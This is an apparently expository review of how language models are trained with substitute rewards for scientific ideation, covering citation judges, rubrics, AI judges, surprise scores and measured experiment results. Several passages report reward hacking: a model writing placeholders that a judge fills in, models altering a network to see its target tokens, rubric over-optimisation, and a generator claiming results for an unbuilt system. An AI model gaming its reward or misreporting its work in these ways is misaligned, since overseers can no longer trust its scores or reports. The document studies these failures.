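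The comparison does not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so a narrower spread among them could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by nearly 5%. Any group of papers that share a method would also probably show some narrowing, because their abstracts use similar words. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They also found that the papers citing a single AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing a single non-AI paper.

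The study is weak evidence about discovery systems because most of the AI in it was older statistical software for classifying or simplifying data, and people normally chose the questions. It is better evidence about human incentives, since scientists can advance their careers by working on topics that already have plenty of data. A discovery system whose rewards depended on existing datasets would have a similar incentive.

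### The easy problem and the hard problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, describe what these cases have in common by distinguishing an "easy problem" of AI for science from a "hard problem". In the easy problem, people specify the inputs, the outputs and a way to score the outputs, and the AI finds the best solution, though this may still take years of engineering. The hard problem is to formulate the problem itself by deciding what a theory should explain and what constraints it should satisfy.

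Their best example is AlphaFold2, the protein model. Biologists originally wanted to know how a chain of amino acids folds, step by step. AlphaFold2's designers set out to predict only the final shape, which let them use a huge supply of protein sequences. Their choice made the problem easy enough for the AI to solve, but it left the folding process unexplained.

An older program, STAHLp, "discovered" oxygen in a similar way. It received two contradictory statements about what mercury and its oxide are made of, and added oxygen to resolve the contradiction. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier had a harder job because most chemists in continental Europe thought that air did not take part in chemical combinations, so he first had to treat gases as chemicals and start measuring them.

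A program can score attempts at a task only after someone has formulated it, so a fixed reward applies only to what Battleday and Gershman call the easy problem. In 2024 they thought that only humans could solve the hard problem, which is formulating the task. But they also point out that graduate students solve modest versions of it whenever they find something to work on. The hard problem therefore varies in difficulty, and AI systems may solve modest versions well before they produce anything like relativity.

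### Basic research is not always hard to check

The arguments so far concern theories of nature, which are only part of basic research. The table compares those theories with the proofs, chip programs and drug trials mentioned earlier.

| | Quick to check | Slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | A proof in number theory, which Lean can check | A new theory of the planets in 1543 |
| Applied research | A faster method for a calculation on a graphics chip, which a program can test and time | A new drug, which needs years of trials in patients |

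The proposal assigns the top row to the discovery system and the bottom row to the application system, but the difficulty of training depends mostly on the column. A discovery system trained only on tasks with quick checks would become something close to an AI mathematician, and it might not get any better at theories of nature. Grouping tasks only by ease of training would put theorems and chip software in the same system.

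The two cases are slow for different reasons. Doctors can agree before a drug trial on what would count as success, and then they need time, money and patients to run it. Astronomers in 1543 had no agreed way to weigh a theory's accuracy against its other virtues, and more money would not have given them one. Applied research starts from a specific aim, which usually suggests a test. Basic research often has no such aim, so the discovery system would probably get more than its share of tasks with no agreed test.

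### Rewarding short theories

When there is no test for a discovery, one option is to rely on people's judgment, for example by counting citations. Some researchers have instead tried to measure a property of the discovery itself, such as simplicity. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best theory is the one with the smallest total of the bits needed to write it down and the bits needed to record the errors it leaves. A theory with a special rule for every planet takes many bits to write down, and a crude theory leaves large errors that take many bits to record, so both score poorly.

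Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, applied this idea to formulas. Their program receives a table of numbers and looks for an equation that fits. It uses a neural network to find symmetries that break the problem into smaller ones, and it tries out formulas in order of length. Among those that are accurate enough, it picks the one with the lowest score:

```
description length  =  log2(N)  +  λ × log2(error / 10^-15)
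```

Here N is the formula's position in the list of everything the program has tried, so longer formulas have a larger N. The weight λ is the square root of the number of data points. The second term is zero if the error is below 10^-15. With 100 data points, λ is 10, so halving the error reduces the second term by 10 bits, which is just enough to offset using a formula about a thousand times further down the list.

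AI Feynman found all 100 of the equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software found 71. On a harder set, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%.

However, the program started with most of the concepts in place. For Newton's law of gravitation, its table had columns for the gravitational constant, the two masses and the positions of both objects, with their units. Battleday and Gershman point out that Newton had to come up with the constant and decide that nothing else mattered. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) also criticises the benchmark for letting constants of nature vary like ordinary measurements. Because the equations came from textbooks, finding them tested the method but added nothing to physics.

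Simplicity has a mixed record as a guide to which theories are right. In 1905 it would have helped physicists choose between Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, which explained the known experiments about equally well, because Einstein's theory needed only two principles and no ether. But J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, was wrong even though it was simple and fitted what physicists knew at the time.

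Keeping several candidate theories is safer than keeping one. *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) retains every formula unless another is both simpler and more accurate. Even this rule would have eliminated Copernicus's model, because Ptolemy's was both simpler and more accurate.

The result also depends on which data the theory has to cover. Newton's laws look far more economical if they have to account for falling objects as well as planets. Someone has to decide that the two belong together, which is part of the hard problem.

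### Rewarding surprise

Another proposed signal is surprise. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and the system writes and runs code to test it. The system also asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result, and measures surprise by how much the answers change.

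Suppose the model answers ten times on each occasion. It says yes eight times before the test and once afterwards. The method starts from an even prior, which works like one extra yes and one extra no, and it pools all the answers to get the later belief:

```
belief before  =  (1 + 8) / (2 + 10)      =  0.75
belief after   =  (1 + 8 + 1) / (2 + 20)  =  0.45
```

The belief has crossed 0.5, so the finding counts as surprising. The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree and spends more time on branches that have produced surprises, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. The language model itself does not change, so this is search rather than reinforcement learning.

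Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. People with graduate degrees in science and engineering then judged a sample of the findings and found 67% of them surprising too. When the researchers instead rewarded hypotheses that the model simply called surprising, people found 11% surprising.

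In an early use of AutoDiscovery, according to The AI Economy's *Ai2's AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*, the tool found that breast cancer patients with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in TP53 than chance would predict. The two mutations might help a tumour in the same way, or cells with both might die. A less exciting possibility is that they are common in different subtypes of breast cancer. Ai2's Bodhisattwa Majumder says that surprising results are worth looking at, and that one or two from a run might be worth a paper.

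Surprise is a flawed score because it depends on what the model believed beforehand, so a fact that every specialist knows can still count as surprising. Chance results can count too. If all 500 hypotheses about a dataset were false and each had a 5% chance of looking true, about 25 would look true, and the ones the model had doubted would look like discoveries. The researchers checked one dataset and found that about 98% of the experiments and the code were sound, but a sound analysis can still pick up a chance pattern that disappears in new data.

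Surprising findings were also not especially valuable. The human judges' average scores varied little across the four rewards used to guide the search, ranging from 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and from 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness.

A model trained to maximize surprise can raise its score by finding remarkable results, but also by making worse predictions before each test.

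## Training on citations, rubrics and AI judges

Since late 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models on ill-defined scientific work, such as planning a study or proposing what to study next. No program can tell whether a proposal is good, so each group chose a substitute reward, a score that a computer can produce quickly and that should roughly track the proposal's quality. The models learned to earn higher rewards, but it is harder to tell whether they got better at science, because none of the groups carried out the proposals.

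### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Citations record which results other scientists used, and they exist for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to train an AI judge. They started with 2.1 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, so that an older paper would not win just because it had more time to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the two papers' citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics.

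For each training question, the judge saw the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and had to pick the one with more citations. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the training compared attempts in groups, as it does for proofs. Predicting citations is therefore a verifiable task, but it is uncertain whether citations measure scientific value.

Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs of papers. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training.

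Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge had learned only to recognise fashionable topics or the style of well-known research groups. They used 541 pairs of papers that shared a faculty author and 245 pairs on very similar topics, and training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. The 30-billion-parameter judge also improved from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. These results suggest that the judge learned something about the papers themselves. But an abstract usually reports results, and a paper can attract citations because its method worked. A new idea has no results yet, so predicting citations for ideas is a different task.

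### Ideas that win a tournament

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator received the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote eight follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won:

```
reward of idea i  =  1/(G - 1)  ×  sum of s(i, j) over all other ideas j

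G        =  number of ideas in the group
s(i, j)  =  1 if idea i beats idea j, and 0 if it loses
```

Eight ideas make 28 pairs to compare, and an idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7 = 0.71. Comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one on its own. Unlike a group of failed proofs, a tournament also always gives the model something to learn from, because some of the eight ideas always win more often than others. But the average reward is always one half, however good the ideas are, so a developer can't use it to tell whether they are improving.

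In a separate test, three other AI models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared ideas from the generator before and after training, using 200 papers as starting points. The majority chose the trained generator's idea in 81.5% of cases. Like the judge used in training, these models judged which idea would get more citations. The result shows that models other than the one that supplied the reward also favored the trained generator's ideas, but it is weak evidence of the ideas' scientific merit.

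Another comparison suggests that the citation data mattered less than the headline figure implies. When Tong and colleagues used a judge that had not been trained on citations, the resulting generator still beat its starting model in 73.0% of cases. An even contest would be 50%, so most of the gain came from optimising for an ordinary language model's judgements.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan argue in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) that a judge trained on whole abstracts can respond to popular topics or to how the results are worded. They had a language model extract the research goal and the main idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They then trained a reward model to sort the ideas into five classes by citations per year. It chose the right class 48.0% of the time, against 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Each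 goal came with only the idea from its own paper, so the reward model could still have learned which goals were popular instead of which ideas were good.

Their generator received a research goal and proposed an idea, which three AI evaluators compared with the idea in the real paper. The share of ideas that a majority of evaluators judged to have enough potential impact rose from 30.66% before training to 51.66% after. Approval rates varied widely between evaluators. GPT-4.1 approved 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas, while GPT-5.1 approved 19.9%, up from 3.45% before training. All three evaluators found an improvement, so the improvement is more believable than any of these percentages.

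One of the trained model's proposals shows a possible side effect of the training. It describes a system for detecting attempts to fool face recognition and states that the system achieves the best known performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built it. Kale and colleagues present the proposal as a success because of its technical detail. In a handover, such a statement could lead the application system to treat a guess as an established result.

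### Grading research plans with rubrics

Citations give each paper a single number, whereas a rubric breaks quality down into a list of requirements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model at Meta to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each one a research goal, a ten-item rubric and a short reference solution. One goal was to improve the instructions for software tools so that language models could use the tools better. Some items in its rubric repeated demands in the goal, such as full automation, and others covered points the goal didn't mention, such as knowing when to stop editing.

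The model being trained was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A copy of the starting model, which did not change during training, graded the plan using the rubric and the reference solution. An item counted only if that part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the fraction of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan was too long or in the wrong format. A plan that satisfied seven of ten items would get 0.7, or −0.3 if it were 800 words long.

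The grader was no more capable than the model it graded, but it had the rubric. In a trial with a smaller model, training it to imitate the reference solutions reduced the share of rubric items satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%, while the best version of the rubric training raised the share to 29.7%.

Goel and colleagues also ran the most substantial human test of any of these experiments. Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the starting model and the trained model for 100 research goals, with three experts to a goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The results for particular qualities were much less even:

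| Quality the experts compared | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound and thorough | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without unnecessary complexity | 36.4% |

A model can satisfy more rubric items by adding steps to a plan, which would explain why the plans became more thorough but harder to carry out.

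Experts were too expensive to use for every comparison, so Goel and colleagues relied on AI judges for medicine and other fields. They checked those judges against the machine-learning experts with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of judgements agree beyond what chance would produce:

```
kappa  =  (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

The AI judges and the experts had an agreement score of 0.297, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, this score means they agreed on about 65% of the plans. Such a judge can detect an average improvement over hundreds of plans, but it is unreliable for deciding which of two particular plans is better.

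### When the score rises and the plans get worse

During training, the frozen grader's marks kept rising. Goel and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, grade the plans, but its marks did not count toward the reward. The two sets of marks rose together at first, then began to diverge after about step 120. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to mark them too highly. The researchers therefore used the trained model from step 100.

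In over-optimisation, the substitute reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This can happen even when the reward is sensible. Suppose a grader gives a plan one point for each control experiment. The first control adds 1 to the plan's real value, the second 0.8, the third 0.6, and so on down to zero for the sixth and all later controls. Each control also uses time and money worth 0.4.

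| Controls in the plan | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Real value minus cost | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Adding controls improves both the grader's score and the quality of the plan, up to four controls. Beyond four, the score still rises but the plan gets worse, and with eight controls it is worse than a plan with none. Because the training algorithm uses only the grader's score, it still favors adding controls beyond four.

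Stopping early works only if a developer has another measure that shows when to stop. Different qualities can also start to decline at different times. In Meta's experiment, the stronger grader scored the plans as less economical as training went on, while the weaker grader scored them as more economical. The experts' low feasibility figure comes from the step-100 model, so feasibility had already suffered before the overall marks diverged.

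Later work on rubrics separates some of the causes of over-optimisation. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes graders that gave credit for information entirely missing from an answer. The training reward rose even as the answers satisfied less of the rubric, according to three stronger models whose verdict had to be unanimous.

A better grader reduces such mistakes but can't add requirements missing from the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its starting model when strong AI judges used the rubric, but lost when the same class of judges compared the answers as a whole. The rubric left out qualities such as conciseness and factual precision.

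Adding up rubric items also causes trouble, because many easy items can outweigh one essential item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on medical questions, its answers covered more of the rubric but were less appropriate by physicians' criteria than before training. The proposed remedy is to group the items and give credit only when an answer satisfies every item in a group. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests leaving out some items at random during training, so that a model can't rely on any single one. Both remedies make a rubric harder to exploit, but they still depend on the rubric listing the right requirements.

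### Rewarding a match with a published paper

Another approach is to withhold a published paper's idea from the model and reward the model for coming up with it. The judge then only has to decide whether the model's idea is similar to the paper's, which should be easier than deciding whether an idea is good.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) took accepted papers from two machine-learning conferences and used a language model to turn each into a research question that did not reveal the solution. The model being trained proposed an answer. An AI judge saw the question, the paper's own idea and the proposal, and gave a reward of 1 if the proposal matched the paper's idea and 0 otherwise.

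The model learned to earn the reward without proposing anything. It wrote incomplete text with a placeholder such as "... the answer part ...". The judge had access to the real idea and filled in the gap while reasoning. It then compared its own completion with the paper and awarded 1 because the two matched.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty sets of instructions for the judge and tested changes on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. When the judge used a single AI call, 85% of the proposals it passed were real matches. In the final version, two copies of a language model analyse the match and respond to each other's arguments, and a third copy reads the debate and decides. Every proposal this version passed in the test was a real match, but it passed only 30% of the real matches.

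When good attempts are rare, false passes do more harm than false failures, so the judge's strictness is sensible, but it slows training. If one proposal in ten is a match, the judge rewards 3% of proposals, and 78% of groups of eight contain no reward, compared with 43% under a perfect judge. Its perfect record also rests on a small sample. Even if all 177 examples had been real matches, the judge would have passed only about 53, too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent. With further training, a model could learn to exploit errors that rare.

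Experts then scored proposals for 30 open questions from PhD candidates on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with the starting model, average novelty rose from 2.83 to 3.43 and expected effectiveness from 2.93 to 3.38, while feasibility fell from 3.29 to 3.13. The trained model had written ten proposals for each question and selected the one it considered most novel, which may explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because AI evaluators also found the trained model's ideas more novel without this selection.

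*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for partial matches. The model reads summaries of two "parent" papers and predicts the main insight of a later paper that combined them. The paper's example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose parents would be a paper on deep neural networks and a paper on learning by playing against oneself. An AI judge scores the similarity between the prediction and the real insight from 1 to 10, and this score is the reward. To make over-optimisation less likely, the researchers used one judge for training and another for testing.

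The trained model has four billion parameters, but it scored 34% higher than Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro on test papers whose parents had not appeared in its training. Untrained models averaged a little under 5, the score for getting roughly the right topic but missing the central contribution. In a small check, two PhD students rated 30 pairs of predictions, and their ratings favoured the trained model more strongly than the AI judge's did. The citation judge from Tong and colleagues also rated the trained model's predictions above the starting model's 68% of the time.

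The task leaves out much of the creative work. A language model chose the two parent papers after reading the later paper, whereas a scientist has to find which two papers, out of millions, belong together. The test papers date from after July 2023, but the starting model came out in 2025, so its original training may have included some of them. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Gemini 3 Pro could have had the same advantage.

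Rewarding a system for matching the published paper also scores every other good idea as a failure. Researchers could have combined the same two parents in many ways, and the published paper is only one of them. A discovery system trained this way would learn to predict what the field was about to do anyway. That could speed up research, but the system wouldn't be rewarded for proposing ideas the field would have missed.

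### Learning one researcher's taste

All these rewards assume that a single standard can serve everyone. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, instead trained a separate reward model for each of five raters. The raters were two PhD researchers and three AI models, and each rated the same 2,000 ideas, which language models had written in response to 400 real requests from researchers. The researchers then measured how often each reward model put two ideas in the order that a given rater preferred. Some of the results were:

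| Whose preferences the model had to predict | Trained on Claude Haiku's ratings | Trained on PhD 1's ratings | Trained on PhD 2's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 91.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 54.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 45.8% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

The two people's tastes were similar enough that a reward model trained on one person's ratings predicted the other's fairly well. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings did slightly worse than chance at predicting PhD 2's. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the AI-trained reward models also received a summary of the literature. Two people are also too few to represent scientists in general. Still, a reward based on an AI model's opinion could clearly lead a generator away from what a particular scientist wants.

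Each reward model was then used to train a separate idea generator. A language model rewrote each idea in neutral wording before it was scored, so that persuasive language would not raise the score. The reward was the predicted taste score minus penalties for excessive length, wrong format and five kinds of weakness, such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing a study that would be hard to carry out.

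PhD 1 preferred the resulting ideas to those of GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 comparisons, and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. These results are weak, because chance alone would produce at least 19 wins in 30 about one time in ten, and at least 17 about three times in ten. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. The three AI raters preferred ideas from their own generators in 57% to 68% of 76 comparisons each.

In the clearest finding, GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI raters, preferred the full version to the one without penalties for weak ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. It did so even though the generator without penalties had trained on a model of Terra's preferences. A model trained to imitate a person's or an AI's preferences can therefore be easy to exploit even when it predicts their ratings well.

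### Transfer between fields

If these models learned general habits of good research, training in one field should help in others. The best evidence comes from citations, because the right answers don't depend on an AI judge. Tong and colleagues trained another version of their 30-billion-parameter judge only on computer science, and it improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. Training on physics papers too raised the physics score to 81.2%, so part of the skill seems to be specific to the field. The judge trained on all the arXiv fields improved from 65.0% to 70.6% on biology papers from another website, but that is only nine more right answers out of 160 pairs.

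Training a model on papers from one field can improve its performance in others. Goel and colleagues found that a version of the plan writer trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals. On goals from arXiv, it beat the version trained on arXiv papers. They suggest that the arXiv papers were of lower quality because they had not been peer-reviewed. He-Yueya and colleagues trained their model only on computational linguistics papers, and it improved in all eight fields they tested, including physics and economics.

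AI judges scored the transfer in both of these experiments, so it has two possible explanations. The models may have learned something useful in any field, such as making a specific proposal and justifying each step, or they may have learned a style that AI judges score highly in any field. Human experts in medicine or economics could help to separate the two explanations, but neither experiment used them for this purpose.

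Even if the training really transferred, people would still have to do much of the hard part, which is formulating the question. The training tasks supplied a research goal, a question, a user's request or a pair of papers to combine. The generator that Tong and colleagues trained had the most freedom, but it still started from a paper that was already highly cited.

### What a preference for an idea is worth

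Experts can often find a flaw in a proposal without running the experiment, so their preference is some evidence of its value. But they often disagree with each other. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written research proposals from 105 computer scientists. When two or more experts judged the same pair, their verdicts on overall quality agreed 56.8% of the time, with ties counting as half a vote for each side. The best AI judge matched the experts' preferences 72.56% of the time. AI judges did especially badly on feasibility, which also fell in the human tests of both the rubric training and the debate training.

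Feasibility may matter more than these rewards suggest. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a language model propose 200 ideas using only literature from before June 2023, then looked for similar papers from the following 30 months. Half the ideas came from a system that could search the literature. An AI judge gave the two halves almost identical average marks, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but 81% of the ideas from the system with literature search resembled at least one later paper, compared with 42% of the others. Among the ideas from that system, those the judge considered more feasible tended to match better-cited papers (correlation +0.25), while those it considered more novel tended to do worse (−0.29).

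Jiang concludes that training on an AI judge's scores may produce ideas that sound impressive but have little substance. The unbuilt face-recognition system and the plans with superfluous detail fit this conclusion. The negative correlation with novelty is weaker evidence, because an original idea is less likely to resemble anything that appears within 30 months. Such an idea would score zero on this measure, as would a worthless one.

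Citations have a similar bias toward work that a field is ready to use. They suit basic research in one way, because they can reward a result that helps other scientists but has no practical application. But a reward based on a few years of citations would have given little credit to Prout's idea about atomic weights, which took about a century to make sense.

These judges are more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding what is true. The best AI judge agrees with experts roughly 73% of the time. If a judge had that accuracy and 5% of ideas were worth pursuing, about 12% of the ideas it passed would be worth pursuing. A laboratory that tested only those ideas would waste far less effort, although about seven out of eight would still fail. It would also miss about a quarter of the good ideas, and a judge trained on past papers would be most likely to reject the unfamiliar ones.

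## Training on the results of experiments

Citations, rubrics and AI judges all score an idea before anyone has tried it. A developer could instead run the experiment and use the result as the reward. Running experiments costs far more but avoids a mistake that readers of written proposals make.

### How ideas fared when people tried them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had generated 24. Each idea was a new way to prompt language models, for example to reduce their social bias or improve their mathematics. The researchers chose their preferred topics, and each received a random idea from those topics without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing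 a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method.

Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers from 1 to 10. Other experts had already scored the same ideas as written proposals.

| Average score | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
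| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas on every measure. This lead disappeared once people carried out the ideas. The human ideas then scored slightly higher, although with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger that scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and this result was statistically significant on all four measures.

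Reviewers of the written proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it was hard to predict whether they would. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. A smaller part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores came from overambitious plans. Six AI ideas called for people to judge the outputs, and the researchers used automatic grading instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left out these six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

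The people who worked on AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113. This may have hurt the results a little, but reviewers gave both groups the same average mark for code quality and almost the same mark for sticking to the original idea.

This weakens the evidence from training on rubrics, where experts compared written plans. The plans' average mark rose by 0.58 points out of 10 after training, whereas the AI ideas in this study lost 1.88 points for effectiveness once people tried them. The two studies used different scales and tasks, so the trained plans might still be better, but such a small gain in marks for written plans is little reason to expect better experiments. Scores before and after execution were also only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with experts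 about proposals could therefore still be poor at picking the ones that work.

The study covers only prompting methods and one model that is now old. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better, but someone would have to carry them out to know.

### Using measured results as the reward

Members of the same Stanford group then automated the experiments in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They used one language model to propose ideas in ordinary English and another, or a second copy of the same one, to turn each idea into code. A scheduler ran the code on GPUs and returned a score. The two tasks were to train a small language model faster and to improve the reinforcement learning of a model that solves mathematics problems.

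The researchers first used the scores to guide a search. In each round, the model received earlier ideas with their results, then wrote both variations on ideas that had beaten the starting point and completely new ideas. The search gradually shifted toward the variations. Within ten rounds, it raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. It also cut the training time on the other task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, still far slower than the best human solution, which took 2.1 minutes.

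The search did not change the model that proposed the ideas. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using the measured results as the reward. On the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 training steps, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. The average started below the 48.0% baseline partly because ideas whose code failed got a reward of zero.

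The model had learned to repeat itself. On the other task, versions of two simple changes to the network or its training made up 51 of the first 128 ideas, and 119 of 128 by step 68. This can happen because the advantage formula favours ideas with higher average scores. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50, while a risky one scores 0.70 one time in twenty and otherwise fails and scores 0. The risky idea averages 0.035, so training will favour the safe one. But the risky idea is better for discovery, because 128 attempts at it would produce about six results of 0.70, while 128 safe attempts would produce none.

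Failed code made the problem worse. Ideas that followed a long chain of reasoning were less likely to run, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training. Whether an idea runs also depends on which model writes the code. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when Claude wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. A score of zero can therefore reflect a bad idea or a bad implementation. The researchers tried penalizing similar ideas and rewarding longer answers, but they saw no clear gains early on and stopped.

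A reward based on measured results can still be flawed. During early development, models changed the small network several times so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. This improved the score without improving the network, so the researchers had to lock the evaluation code.

### Forecasting which idea will work

Running experiments on every idea is slow, so some researchers train models to predict the results. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built their training data from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their scores on benchmarks. They started with 1,918 rankings for language tasks. For each method, a language model wrote a description of the idea that left out its name and results. The researchers then paired methods from the same benchmark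 whose scores clearly differed. This gave 11,488 pairs, of which they checked 869 by hand and kept those for testing.

Each model received the benchmark's goal and two ideas, and had to pick the idea that had scored higher. As with the citation judge, an answer counted only if it was right with the ideas presented in both orders. A model with 8 billion parameters got 20.1% of the pairs right before training and 77.1% after training on the correct answers. GPT-5, which had no special training, got 61.1%.

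Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its choices. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of +3 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, with up to 1 point added or subtracted for format. The first version stopped giving reasons partway through training. When the researchers penalised very short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. It was still right 72.7% of the time. A version first trained on examples of reasoning from real papers kept giving coherent explanations and was right 71.4% of the time. Because the reward depended almost entirely on the answer, even coherent explanations may not show how the model reached it.

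The forecasts were much less accurate outside language benchmarks. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the model trained on answers alone scored 45.7%, the best reinforcement learning version scored 49.1%, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Part of the drop may be because these pairs included close contests that the main test left out.

These figures are also hard to interpret because the score expected from guessing depends on how consistent the model is. A model that guesses separately for each order would score 25%, but one that keeps the same guess in both orders would score 50%. On the main test, the trained models made the same choice in both orders for more than 85% of pairs. If the model that scored 45.7% was also consistent on 85% of the new pairs, it was right on about 54% of those, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

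The results were more encouraging on another test, which used 1,750 pairs that a different group had collected from several fields. The best trained version scored 67.5%, while an earlier system that combined GPT-4.1 with a literature search had scored 51.4%.

Every idea in this work had done well enough to appear in a paper. A discovery system would need to sort through its own proposals, many of which would not work at all. Spotting a complete failure might be easier than ranking two published methods, or it might take a different skill. Mule and colleagues did not test their model as a filter for new ideas.

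### Training on predictions

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and used predicted results as the reward to train a model to suggest better ways of training other language models. Testing one suggestion on a network with 486 million parameters took about 45 hours on a modern graphics chip. Reinforcement learning might need 25,600 such tests, which would cost more than $16 million.

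Their method has five steps:

1. The researchers run 100 real experiments and give the results to a predictor, in this case OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The predictor reads these results in its prompt, and its own network does not change.
2. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a training recipe and the results of up to eight earlier changes to it, then writes eight new suggestions.
3. The predictor estimates how much each suggestion would improve the recipe. The researchers add a bonus for unusual kinds of change and give low rewards to repeats and to suggestions that can't be implemented.
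4. The researchers train the smaller model on these rewards by reinforcement learning.
5. Three times during training, the researchers run some of the suggestions that the predictor rates most highly and add the real results to its prompt.

The whole process used 200 real experiments. To test the trained model, the researchers ran its suggestions for recipes it had not seen in training. The table gives the results for ordinary language models, with gains in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. A positive number means the new recipe led to better text prediction than the old one.

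| Source of the suggestions | Average gain | Best of four suggestions | Suggestions that made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70.4% |
| The same model with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.0 | 16.5 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 52.5% |
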